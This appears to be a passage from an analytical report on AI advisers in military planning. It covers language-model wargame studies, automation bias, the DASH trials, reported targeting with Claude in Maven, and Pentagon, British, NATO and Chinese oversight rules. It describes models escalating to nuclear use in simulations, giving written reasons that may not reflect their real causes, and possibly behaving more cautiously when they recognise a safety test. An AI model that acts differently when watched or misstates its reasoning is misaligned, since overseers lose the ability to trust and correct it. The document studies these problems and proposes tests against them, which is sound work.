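When Rivera's team removed the nations' goals from the prompt, a significantly smaller share of GPT-3.5's actions were violent or nuclear. The change made no significant difference to GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, which had taken very few such actions to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues also found GPT-3.5 more aggressive when given objectives. It fired on Chinese vessels more often after they added three priorities from the president, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. The model may have treated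 the first priority, protecting American service members, as a reason to shoot.

But different models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the game cannot be the whole explanation. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic threats and ended after 16 turns. Training text alone doesn't explain the differences either. GPT-4-Base lacks only the later stages of GPT-4's training, yet it launched about 20 nuclear attacks per run, while GPT-4 launched none. Part of that gap may exist because GPT-4-Base understands instructions less well.

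If objectives are the main cause, that is little reassurance to an army, because its staff nearly always gives an adviser an objective, such as holding a town or forcing an enemy to withdraw. The version of the game that stayed peaceful least resembles a request for military advice.

### Separating the causes

An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping one crisis fixed and varying four features independently:

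- Each side either receives an explicit objective or sets its own.
- The players either choose from a menu or write their own moves.
- Escalation either gains territory or doesn't.
- The model has received extra training either on accounts of crises that ended peacefully or on the same amount of unrelated text.

This gives 16 combinations. With 100 runs of each, or 1,600 games in total, researchers could reliably tell a 20 percent rate of nuclear use from a 40 percent rate. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, so 1,600 games of the same length would produce about 60 million words, which software can easily generate but nobody would read in full.

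If the game is mainly responsible, nuclear use should be rare when players have no set objective and gain nothing by escalating, and extra training on peaceful outcomes should change little. If the training text is responsible, nuclear use should persist in that neutral game and fall after the extra training. A mixed result is quite likely. For example, an objective might cause escalation only in models trained on little text about compromise, which researchers would see only by testing different combinations of game and training.

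Someone would have to judge how escalatory the free-form moves are without knowing which version of the game produced them. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several models, because every run of a single model has the same bias.

Human teams should play at least some of the combinations. Payne's study had no human players, so nobody knows how often officers would cross the nuclear threshold in a game that rewards them for it. Without that comparison, a high rate of nuclear use could be due as much to the rules as to the models.

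### What the written reasons reveal

Staff can read a language model's written reasoning without special tools or access to its weights. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. But a model can write a sensible justification for a choice that had some other cause, as people sometimes do.

In one simulation, GPT-4-Base launched a full nuclear attack and gave the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world." Rivera and colleagues collected their models' private reasoning but warn that it probably does not accurately explain why a model made a choice.

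Payne is more optimistic. In Payne's study, each model wrote its assessment and forecast before choosing an action, and the text of each step went into the next, so Payne argues that the reasoning couldn't have been invented afterwards to justify the action. The models' words and actions also matched in some respects. Claude described strategic threats as its limit and never went beyond them. GPT-5.2 wrote about certain defeat when it escalated near a deadline, and the deadline scenarios changed its behaviour.

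This suggests that the written assessment shapes the action, but does not measure whether it does. The model writes the assessment first, so the assessment can affect its choice, but the scenario text remains in the prompt and can also influence the choice directly. Payne also notes that in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position and then chose restraint anyway.

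Some of the models' stated reasoning may only repeat the prompt. The briefing for one role described the leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne presents this as a sign of self-awareness, but Claude wrote similar sentences when it played the same leader. A reason repeated from the prompt may also not explain the model's action. In Lamparth's study, the personalities in the prompts had no measurable effect on the chosen actions, so if a simulated officer had written "as a pacifist, I advise restraint", the stated reason would probably have been false.

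Even an accurate record can mislead readers about whether a model's actions matched its words. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its final move as "strictly limited" to military targets, but the game recorded a strategic nuclear war. The model had chosen a lower rung on the escalation ladder, and an accident in the game had raised the move to that level. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, while the main text says that it did not.

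Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons by changing a possible cause of its answer and checking whether both the answer and the reasons change. In experiments with ordinary test questions, they have added a hint to the prompt and found that models often follow the hint without mentioning it. Neither Payne nor Drinkall ran such a test on crisis decisions. War on the Rocks lists false reports of reasoning among the known problems with AI players.

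The same method would work in a crisis simulation. Claude justified several escalations by quoting a line from its briefing, "this opportunity may not come again". Researchers could delete that line, run the game a hundred more times and see whether Claude escalated just as often. They could also add something that ought to be irrelevant, such as a remark that the commander favours bold action, and check whether Claude changes its plans without mentioning the remark in its written reasons.

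Written reasons are still useful to a staff as an argument for the plan, because an officer can check a claim, such as one about a flooded road, whether or not that claim caused the recommendation. They are much less reliable for finding a hidden fault in the adviser, such as a general tendency to recommend force, because a model with that tendency could produce a respectable military argument every time.

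### When the model recognises a test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Crisis simulations contain many clues that they are tests, such as countries named Purple or State Alpha, choices limited to a fixed list, and escalation to the brink of nuclear war within a few turns.

It is unclear which way this distorts the results. A model that treats the crisis as a game may use nuclear weapons because nobody will die, but give more cautious advice in a real crisis, so a high rate of escalation in a simulation could overstate the danger. A model that suspects it is being tested for safety may hold back and then advise more aggressively in use, in which case a low rate could understate the danger.

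Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences, but in one variation they said that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives. GPT-3.5 took fewer severe actions in that version, if anything, and the other two models they tried showed no significant change. But a model may not treat the prompt's description of its situation as true, and these models date from 2023.

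Testers can make a simulation harder for the model to recognise by using real maps, ordinary message formats and routine headquarters traffic. They can also compare the model's recommendations in simulation with those it makes during a live exercise without showing them to the participants. If the advice differs for the same military problem, the simulated results are a poor guide to what a commander would receive.

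## Human approval of the system's recommendations

Armed forces usually respond to doubts about these systems by promising that a person will approve every plan. That approval is a safeguard only if the person has a fair chance of noticing a bad plan, which depends on what they are shown and how long they have to review it.

### From the simulator to the commander

*The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) summarises the US Army's seven-step planning process. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames them and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into orders. A learning system could propose courses of action at the third step or forecast their results at the fourth and fifth.

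Suppose a trained policy proposes sending a tank company round by the north, as OpSim's did. The people who handle the plan would typically have these views of it:

| Person | Sees | Can check | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst at the simulator | Every simulated battle and its settings | Whether the plan survives different weather or a different enemy | The settings, and which results go to the staff |
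| Staff officer | A route, a forecast of losses and a ranking | Roads, fuel and recent reports about the enemy | The details of the plan and its place on the list |
| Commander | A briefing on two or three plans, with one recommended | The staff's answers to questions | Which plan goes ahead, and when |
| Company commander | An order with a route and a start time | The ground ahead | Very little, apart from reporting a problem |

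The commander who approves a recommendation sees only a summary, while the analyst who knows most about the simulator's weaknesses has the least authority. Suppose a tank company gets through in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs, and nearly all the failures occur when the enemy has moved its artillery. The staff officer receives an estimate of a 90 percent chance of success, and the commander hears "low risk". Nobody has lied, but the commander has not heard about the artillery, which was the most important fact for the decision. If the staff writes into the plan that success depends largely on the artillery staying in place, someone can check its position an hour before the tanks leave.

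Changing a plan also makes its forecast out of date. If the staff officer delays the start by two hours to wait for fuel, someone has to run the new version through the simulation. Under time pressure, staff may be tempted to assume that two hours make no difference.

### How errors get out of the simulator

The makers of China's virtual commander kept it inside a laboratory. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an officer who has watched a plan win a hundred times can write it down in a notebook and take it out of the laboratory.

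Armed forces run simulations so that they can use the findings in real decisions. Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, reports that the game gave Air Force leaders insights into future capabilities and force design. If a simulator made refuelling aircraft too hard to shoot down, the Air Force might buy too few fighters to escort them, and the effects of that mistake would last for decades. Confining software to a simulation stops it from sending orders to real units and usually leaves time for other checks, but it can't stop people from believing a wrong result.

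Another weakness of limiting a system to an advisory role is that a commander can reject any plan it shows but can't choose one it leaves out. If a system generates 300 plans and displays the top three, it has in effect rejected 297 before anyone sees them. The three displayed may all depend on the same error, because that error may have caused the system to rank them highest.

### Experiments on automation bias

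Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

In air defence, both over-reliance on automation and wrongly rejecting its output have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in a Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

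Horowitz and Kahn studied how advice changes people's minds in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

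Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Reliance on it peaked among people with roughly average knowledge and experience of AI, and levelled off among those with more. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust the system more without helping them spot its errors.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the comparison group, while its discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The lower rates probably count only some of the switches. On either count, the cadets switched a little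 more than half as often as the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more sceptical than the public, who clearly agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take another opinion. They got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The switching rate also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones the same as the reverse, so it measures how much influence the adviser had, and only indirectly how much of that influence was harmful.

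Both experiments used pictures with a correct answer and gave people seconds to look at them. A commander reviewing a campaign plan has more time but can't look up the answer afterwards. The cadets' results are therefore weak evidence that experienced officers are safe from automation bias when they approve plans.

### Why better systems get weaker reviews

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all bad plans and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. If 30 percent of a system's plans are bad, then 300 of every 1,000 are bad and 700 are good. The reviewer rejects 150 of the bad plans and 70 of the good ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections are correct.

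Now suppose the developers improve the system until only 3 percent of its plans are bad. The same reviewer rejects 15 bad plans and 97 good ones. Nearly nine in ten rejections are now mistakes, and each mistake annoys somebody and wastes time, so a sensible reviewer starts approving plans with little scrutiny.

Experiments support this. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The improved system is still better overall, since even with no review it lets through 30 bad plans per thousand instead of 150. But an army can't count on the reviewer to be as strong a second safeguard as before. It can plant a few bad plans among the real ones during training, which keeps reviewers alert and measures how many they catch.

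### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti (2025), report that the most effective designs push people to question the system's output and verify it independently. If the system's explanations are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow, they can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

A bad plan can come with a convincing explanation. For example, an officer who reads that a ridge hides the northern route, and accepts this without checking, becomes more confident in the plan but no better informed. Sending a scout to the ridge could show that the plan is wrong.

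A proper test would give officers a mix of good and bad plans, explain half of each, and compare how many of each they accepted with and without explanations. If explanations raised acceptance of good and bad plans alike, they would have made the system more persuasive without helping officers detect its mistakes. The aircraft experiments can't show whether explanations help, because their advisers gave an answer and a description of their training but no reasons.

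### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task in the second trial, in 2025, was to choose the best available weapon against each target, and companies had about two weeks to build tools for it. The task in the third, that autumn, was to propose fuller courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship.

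| Trial | People without the software | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of plans usable | Under a minute; 97 percent usable for the best tool |

Estimates of the speed-up in DASH 2 differ. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a factor of about 400, calculated by dividing the time by the number of plans. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying 16. Either would be a large gain, but staff also have to review the plans they receive.

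*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account of DASH 2, reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. In practice, a staff would read the few solutions ranked highest and rely on the ranking to rule out the rest.

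The errors were also hard to see. A general told Breaking Defense that some plans weren't completely viable because, for example, they called for the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. According to Henley, 70 percent of recommendations were valid in one case, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. One small mistake in the software had therefore made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

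Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a DASH 3 result of 97 percent for the best of several tools and 48 percent for typical human performance. A fair comparison would match the average tool with typical human performance, or the best tool with the best human team. Henley also doesn't say how many plans the percentages are based on.

*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports further caveats from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could use them. None of the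 tools was ready for operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

The software had trouble with weather in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. The high score in DASH 3 is therefore poor evidence that the developers had fixed the problem.

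*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-on experiment. It would be more useful to know how often a crew using the software approves a bad plan, and how often the same crew would have made a worse plan without it.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The time available for human review became a practical issue in the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude ran within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software.

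Kane and Chaudhry take the figure of 1,000 targets from a Washington Post report of March 2026, but they attribute the campaign's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days to Pentagon data. Kahn and colleagues, citing other reporting, support the general claim that Maven brought commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, but they don't give the figure of 1,000, which remains unconfirmed. The targets counted may include places that nobody attacked that day and others that analysts had studied for years before the software ranked them.

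If the figure is right, one reviewer working 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets. The actual staffing may have been quite different. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each could have given every target about 14 minutes of one person's attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army team of 20 using Maven before 2026 matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. At 12 hours each, 2,000 people could have given each target 24 hours of work.

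Adding reviewers doesn't help if one senior officer has to approve every target, because that officer still has only 86 seconds for each one. An army can delegate approval to more officers, approve targets in groups or decide in advance which kinds need a longer look. These options are all reasonable, but each means the senior officer no longer examines every target personally.

An earlier controversy shows the risk of reading too much into such divisions. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. Judging the review in the Iran campaign would require knowing the actual staffing, the time spent on each target and how many targets reviewers rejected. If reviewers rejected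 almost none, the recommendations might be excellent or the reviewers inattentive, and only an independent check of the approved targets could show which.

### The case for taking the advice

A fair assessment has to start with the fact that unaided staff also make mistakes. About half of the human plans in DASH 3 were unusable. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that "the computer does not forget," but many of the people, who had read the same 20 pages as the software's developers, forgot or misremembered them under pressure.

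A late plan can be as useless as a bad one. A staff that needs 19 minutes per plan can produce three in an hour. If each plan has an independent 48 percent chance of being usable, the staff would have no usable plan about one time in seven. A single plan from the best tool would be unusable about one time in 33 and would leave most of the hour for checking it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the trial as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which her crew could build on.

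Some evidence comes from real operations. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, attributes that claim to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Epic Fury is the American name for the Iran campaign. The commander's impression is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but he was close to the events and had good reason to care whether the tool worked. The Vincennes incident shows that distrust can kill people too. Rules that make officers suspicious of every recommendation would lead them to reject some good ones.

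The case for human approval is strongest for problems like those in DASH, where people fail because there is too much to remember and an expert can check the answer quickly. It is weaker for a policy trained in a combat simulator, which typically errs by producing a plan that looks fine to an expert but relies on a false assumption about the enemy. The DASH evaluators judged whether plans were viable and tactically valid, but no real opponent tried to defeat those plans.

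### Keeping human judgement independent

The most thorough safeguard is to have a separate team write its own plan before seeing the system's, so that the staff can compare the two. If the human plan sends forces south and the system's sends them north, the staff knows where to send reconnaissance. Agreement is less informative, since both plans may rely on the same wrong intelligence report. Writing the human plan also keeps the team in practice and provides a backup if the commander rejects the recommendation.

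The US Naval War College tried something similar in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, explains that analysts uploaded data from the game to MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which helped identify key findings. The organisers kept these apart from the human analysts' findings and compared the two sets afterwards.

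Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools can have trouble identifying which player decisions mattered and separating important events from background noise. Analysts who had read the machine's list first might well have missed what it left out. But MAGE analysed a game and did not recommend plans to a commander, so the comparison is better evidence for the procedure than for conclusions about the quality of AI advice.

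Global 21 also showed that it can be hard to tell who made a decision. The simulation needed exact speeds, positions and salvo sizes, which senior players don't normally specify. Officers on a "Battle Watch" filled in these details within the limits of the players' orders, and analysts had to work out who had decided what. A staff that lets software fill in the details of a commander's plan will also need a record of who or what made each decision.

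With delayed disclosure, the same officers write down their own assessment before they see the system's answer, which takes fewer people than a second team. The aircraft experiments used this order, and people still changed their answers up to 23 percent of the time, so the delay doesn't remove the machine's influence. But because the first answer is recorded, a supervisor can see each change and ask what prompted it.

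An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) could count against delaying the system's recommendation. People gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Asking people for their own answer first should protect that effort, but it may make them less willing to change their minds. The best arrangement in the experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This suits fact-checking, where past cases show how often a confident prediction is right. A combat AI's confidence may only show that the situation is familiar from the simulator.

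A commander should ask for at least one alternative plan that would still work if the main assumption behind the system's recommendation were false. If the system recommends a northern route, for example, the alternative should work even if the enemy has put anti-tank missiles in the north. Asking for three plans is not enough, because the system could offer three versions of the northern route. If it can't produce a plan that works without the assumption, the staff learns how much depends on it.

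An opposing team takes the recommended plan and tries to defeat it. Its members need permission to use moves that the simulator doesn't contain, or they will only repeat what training already covered. They can succeed without being better commanders than the system, as an amateur-level attacker showed by beating the Go program KataGo. The team should attack the staff's own plan just as hard. Otherwise the system's plan will look worse only because the team looked harder for its faults.

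How thoroughly a staff can check the system's recommendation depends on how much time it has. The Army's usual planning process takes days or weeks, which is enough time for a second plan and an opposing team. With ten minutes, a staff can do little more than write down its own answer before looking at the system's.

### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps announced a tournament that may show how well people find an AI commander's weaknesses (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). In the commercial wargame Command Professional Edition, players will face an AI from Strategy Robot that uses game theory to adapt its plans. Play runs from December 1, 2026, to April 1, 2027, so there are no results yet.

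One scenario is a battle between two carrier strike groups, and the other involves drone swarms. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI*, players must complete at least five games in each, may play more if licences are available, and will be ranked by the average of their five best scores.

That rule favors people who play more games. If a player's skill stays constant and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, playing 50 games instead of 5 would raise their final average by about 17 points. The final table will therefore be a poor guide to whether people or the AI play better in general.

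Repeated play can expose weaknesses, since a player who fights the same AI 50 times has a good chance of finding a trick that beats it. The organisers could learn a lot by publishing every game in order, including the losses. If players suddenly start winning and keep winning in the same way, they have probably found a weakness, and the next step would be to check whether it lies in the AI or in the wargame. The tournament won't test the AI as an adviser unless some players receive its recommendations, including a few bad ones, and decide which to follow.

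## Who must test and approve these systems

An army can write a second plan, test the system on withheld scenarios and plant bad recommendations in training exercises, but busy organisations mostly take these precautions when a rule requires them to. American rules are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets. Software that only recommends a plan falls under looser rules, many of which officials can waive.

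### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against an enemy who adapts. The technology and data behind them must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Most weapons that select and engage targets on their own need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

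The approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A new version must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

The directive's requirements do not apply to a system that only recommends plans, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It also exempts weapons from the senior approvals if a person selects the targets. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work either, according to Breaking Defense. The directive therefore does not cover a research prototype like the OpSim policy, both because it is not a weapon and because it is research.

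*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting tools under the directive. It probably wouldn't bring in software that recommends sending a brigade across a river, even though a bad recommendation could kill more people than a faulty missile.

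On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year. As of late October, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### Rules for all military AI

The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, cover decision-support software and call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods and data sources can be audited. "Reliable" means that the system has well-defined uses and is tested for those uses throughout its life. The principles don't specify how much understanding is appropriate or how much testing is enough.

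A May 2021 memorandum added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. Alissa Czyz directed a review of this work for the congressional auditor GAO. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by the Arizona station KJZZ, she describes the tenets as a memo that the department has signalled it wants implemented, and "not a department instruction".

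The Pentagon has a new instruction on software, in force since September 8, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it covers software at any price, including national security systems, and links operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and releases new versions. This suits AI that developers retrain every month. But the instruction's tenets concern matters such as security, automation and reuse, so a team could follow them all and still release a system that recommends bad plans.

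The White House memorandum covers AI across the national security agencies and requires them to test and verify it. It gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review, some of which may be classified. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and provides no funding for that work. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It replaced a 2024 memorandum whose accompanying framework required extra risk checks for high-impact uses of AI.

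In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress also told the department to set up a team to assess and oversee its AI models, which should include models that only give advice.

### The January 2026 strategy and waivers

In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a strategy to become an "AI first" fighting force. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the strategy set new development deadlines and directed the department to measure how AI affects its missions. It also changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. Under the strategy, Responsible AI includes using models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military uses.

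According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. Testers could run thousands of simulated scenarios in that time, but they would struggle to organise a brigade exercise.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which Kane and Chaudhry say can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in a statute. The main American requirements then look like this:

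| Requirement | Does it cover a plan recommender? | Who may waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons programmes, set by statute | Rarely | Nobody, except as the statute allows |
| Senior approval under Directive 3000.09 | No | The deputy secretary of defence, for an urgent military need |
| Legal review under Directive 3000.09 | No | Nobody under the directive's own waiver procedure |
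| Departmental rules on testing AI and software | Yes, with gaps | Apparently the Barrier Removal Board |

The extent of the board's authority is uncertain. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental rule, so the board might claim authority over it too, even though the directive has its own procedure.

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress within 30 days of any weapons waiver under the directive. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver is expected to last. The section does not require notice when officials waive a test of decision-support software.

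The Pentagon's position on human approval may also be changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about future systems, but the Pentagon has not released the document.

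### The case for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. He has also said that the Pentagon intends to accept more risk in buying equipment to reduce risk in operations. A tool helps nobody during three years of review, and staff without it make mistakes too, as the human planners in DASH 3 did. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

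This argument works best for equipment whose faults show up in use. If a new radio fails in the rain, soldiers complain and the manufacturer fixes it, so early fielding speeds up improvement. Early use of a plan recommender produces less of this feedback because the staff never sees how the rejected plans would have done.

Testing rules are also only one cause of delay. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though it had already given itself the power to waive many of those rules.

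### GAO on Responsible AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps the rest of the department apply the tenets. Military Times reports that GAO found the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That month, the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

A council that was supposed to discuss problems with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it must meet.

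GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

These ten projects are a small sample from a department with hundreds, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The six teams that had identified risks may also be better prepared than the other four, who may not have looked for any. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that doesn't monitor its system can't tell when its old test results no longer apply.

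The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. By October 22, only eight days after publication, it had done neither. Its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also still listed as open an older recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and the department had provided no new information as of September 2025.

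### Cuts to the independent testing office

The Responsible AI Division gives advice. A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether major weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By September the number had risen to 45, according to Military Times. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the forces' lethality, readiness and efficiency.

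The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some of those dropped had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, there are now nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had received programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO reported this as a risk and did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such shortfalls.

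The office closed two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies. Losing that team may delay the promised extension of the Pentagon's AI testing manual to reinforcement learning.

A plan recommender might never have reached this office anyway. The law focuses on major weapons programmes, and the Pentagon tells its software teams to use a separate acquisition route whose programmes it does not normally treat as major. The office does not oversee many programmes on the faster routes even when they are for weapons. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes using one route for rapid fielding. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee them.

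### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including software that recommends plans, even though it isn't a weapon. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the risks and keep evidence throughout a system's life. The rules bind the ministry's staff, but they are internal policy, not an act of Parliament. The ministry can decide how much of the evidence to publish.

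NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, among them reliability, governability, and explainability and traceability. They cover decision support as well as weapons. Members have agreed to them politically, but each government decides how to test its own systems. A NATO board began work on a certification standard for AI in 2023. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters, so it has to decide for itself what evidence to accept for that system.

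China's governing principle is that the Communist Party commands the armed forces through its Central Military Commission. This binding principle determines who has authority over a machine, but doesn't set a standard of evidence for relying on the machine's advice. It could lead Party leaders to refuse to hand decisions to software, or to prefer software to generals, who can disobey.

Official Chinese writing on military AI is both cautious and ambitious. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper published in 2023. Of the forty that discussed AI in military decision-making, some warned that AI doesn't understand the laws of war and called for a human in the loop, while others predicted a phase in which AI would dominate battlefield decisions. These articles are evidence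 of what officers may discuss in public, but they don't reveal what tests the PLA requires, which outsiders have no way to check.

### International commitments

The clearest treaty obligation comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires governments to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Britain and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends plans counts as a means of warfare, and governments don't have to publish their reviews.

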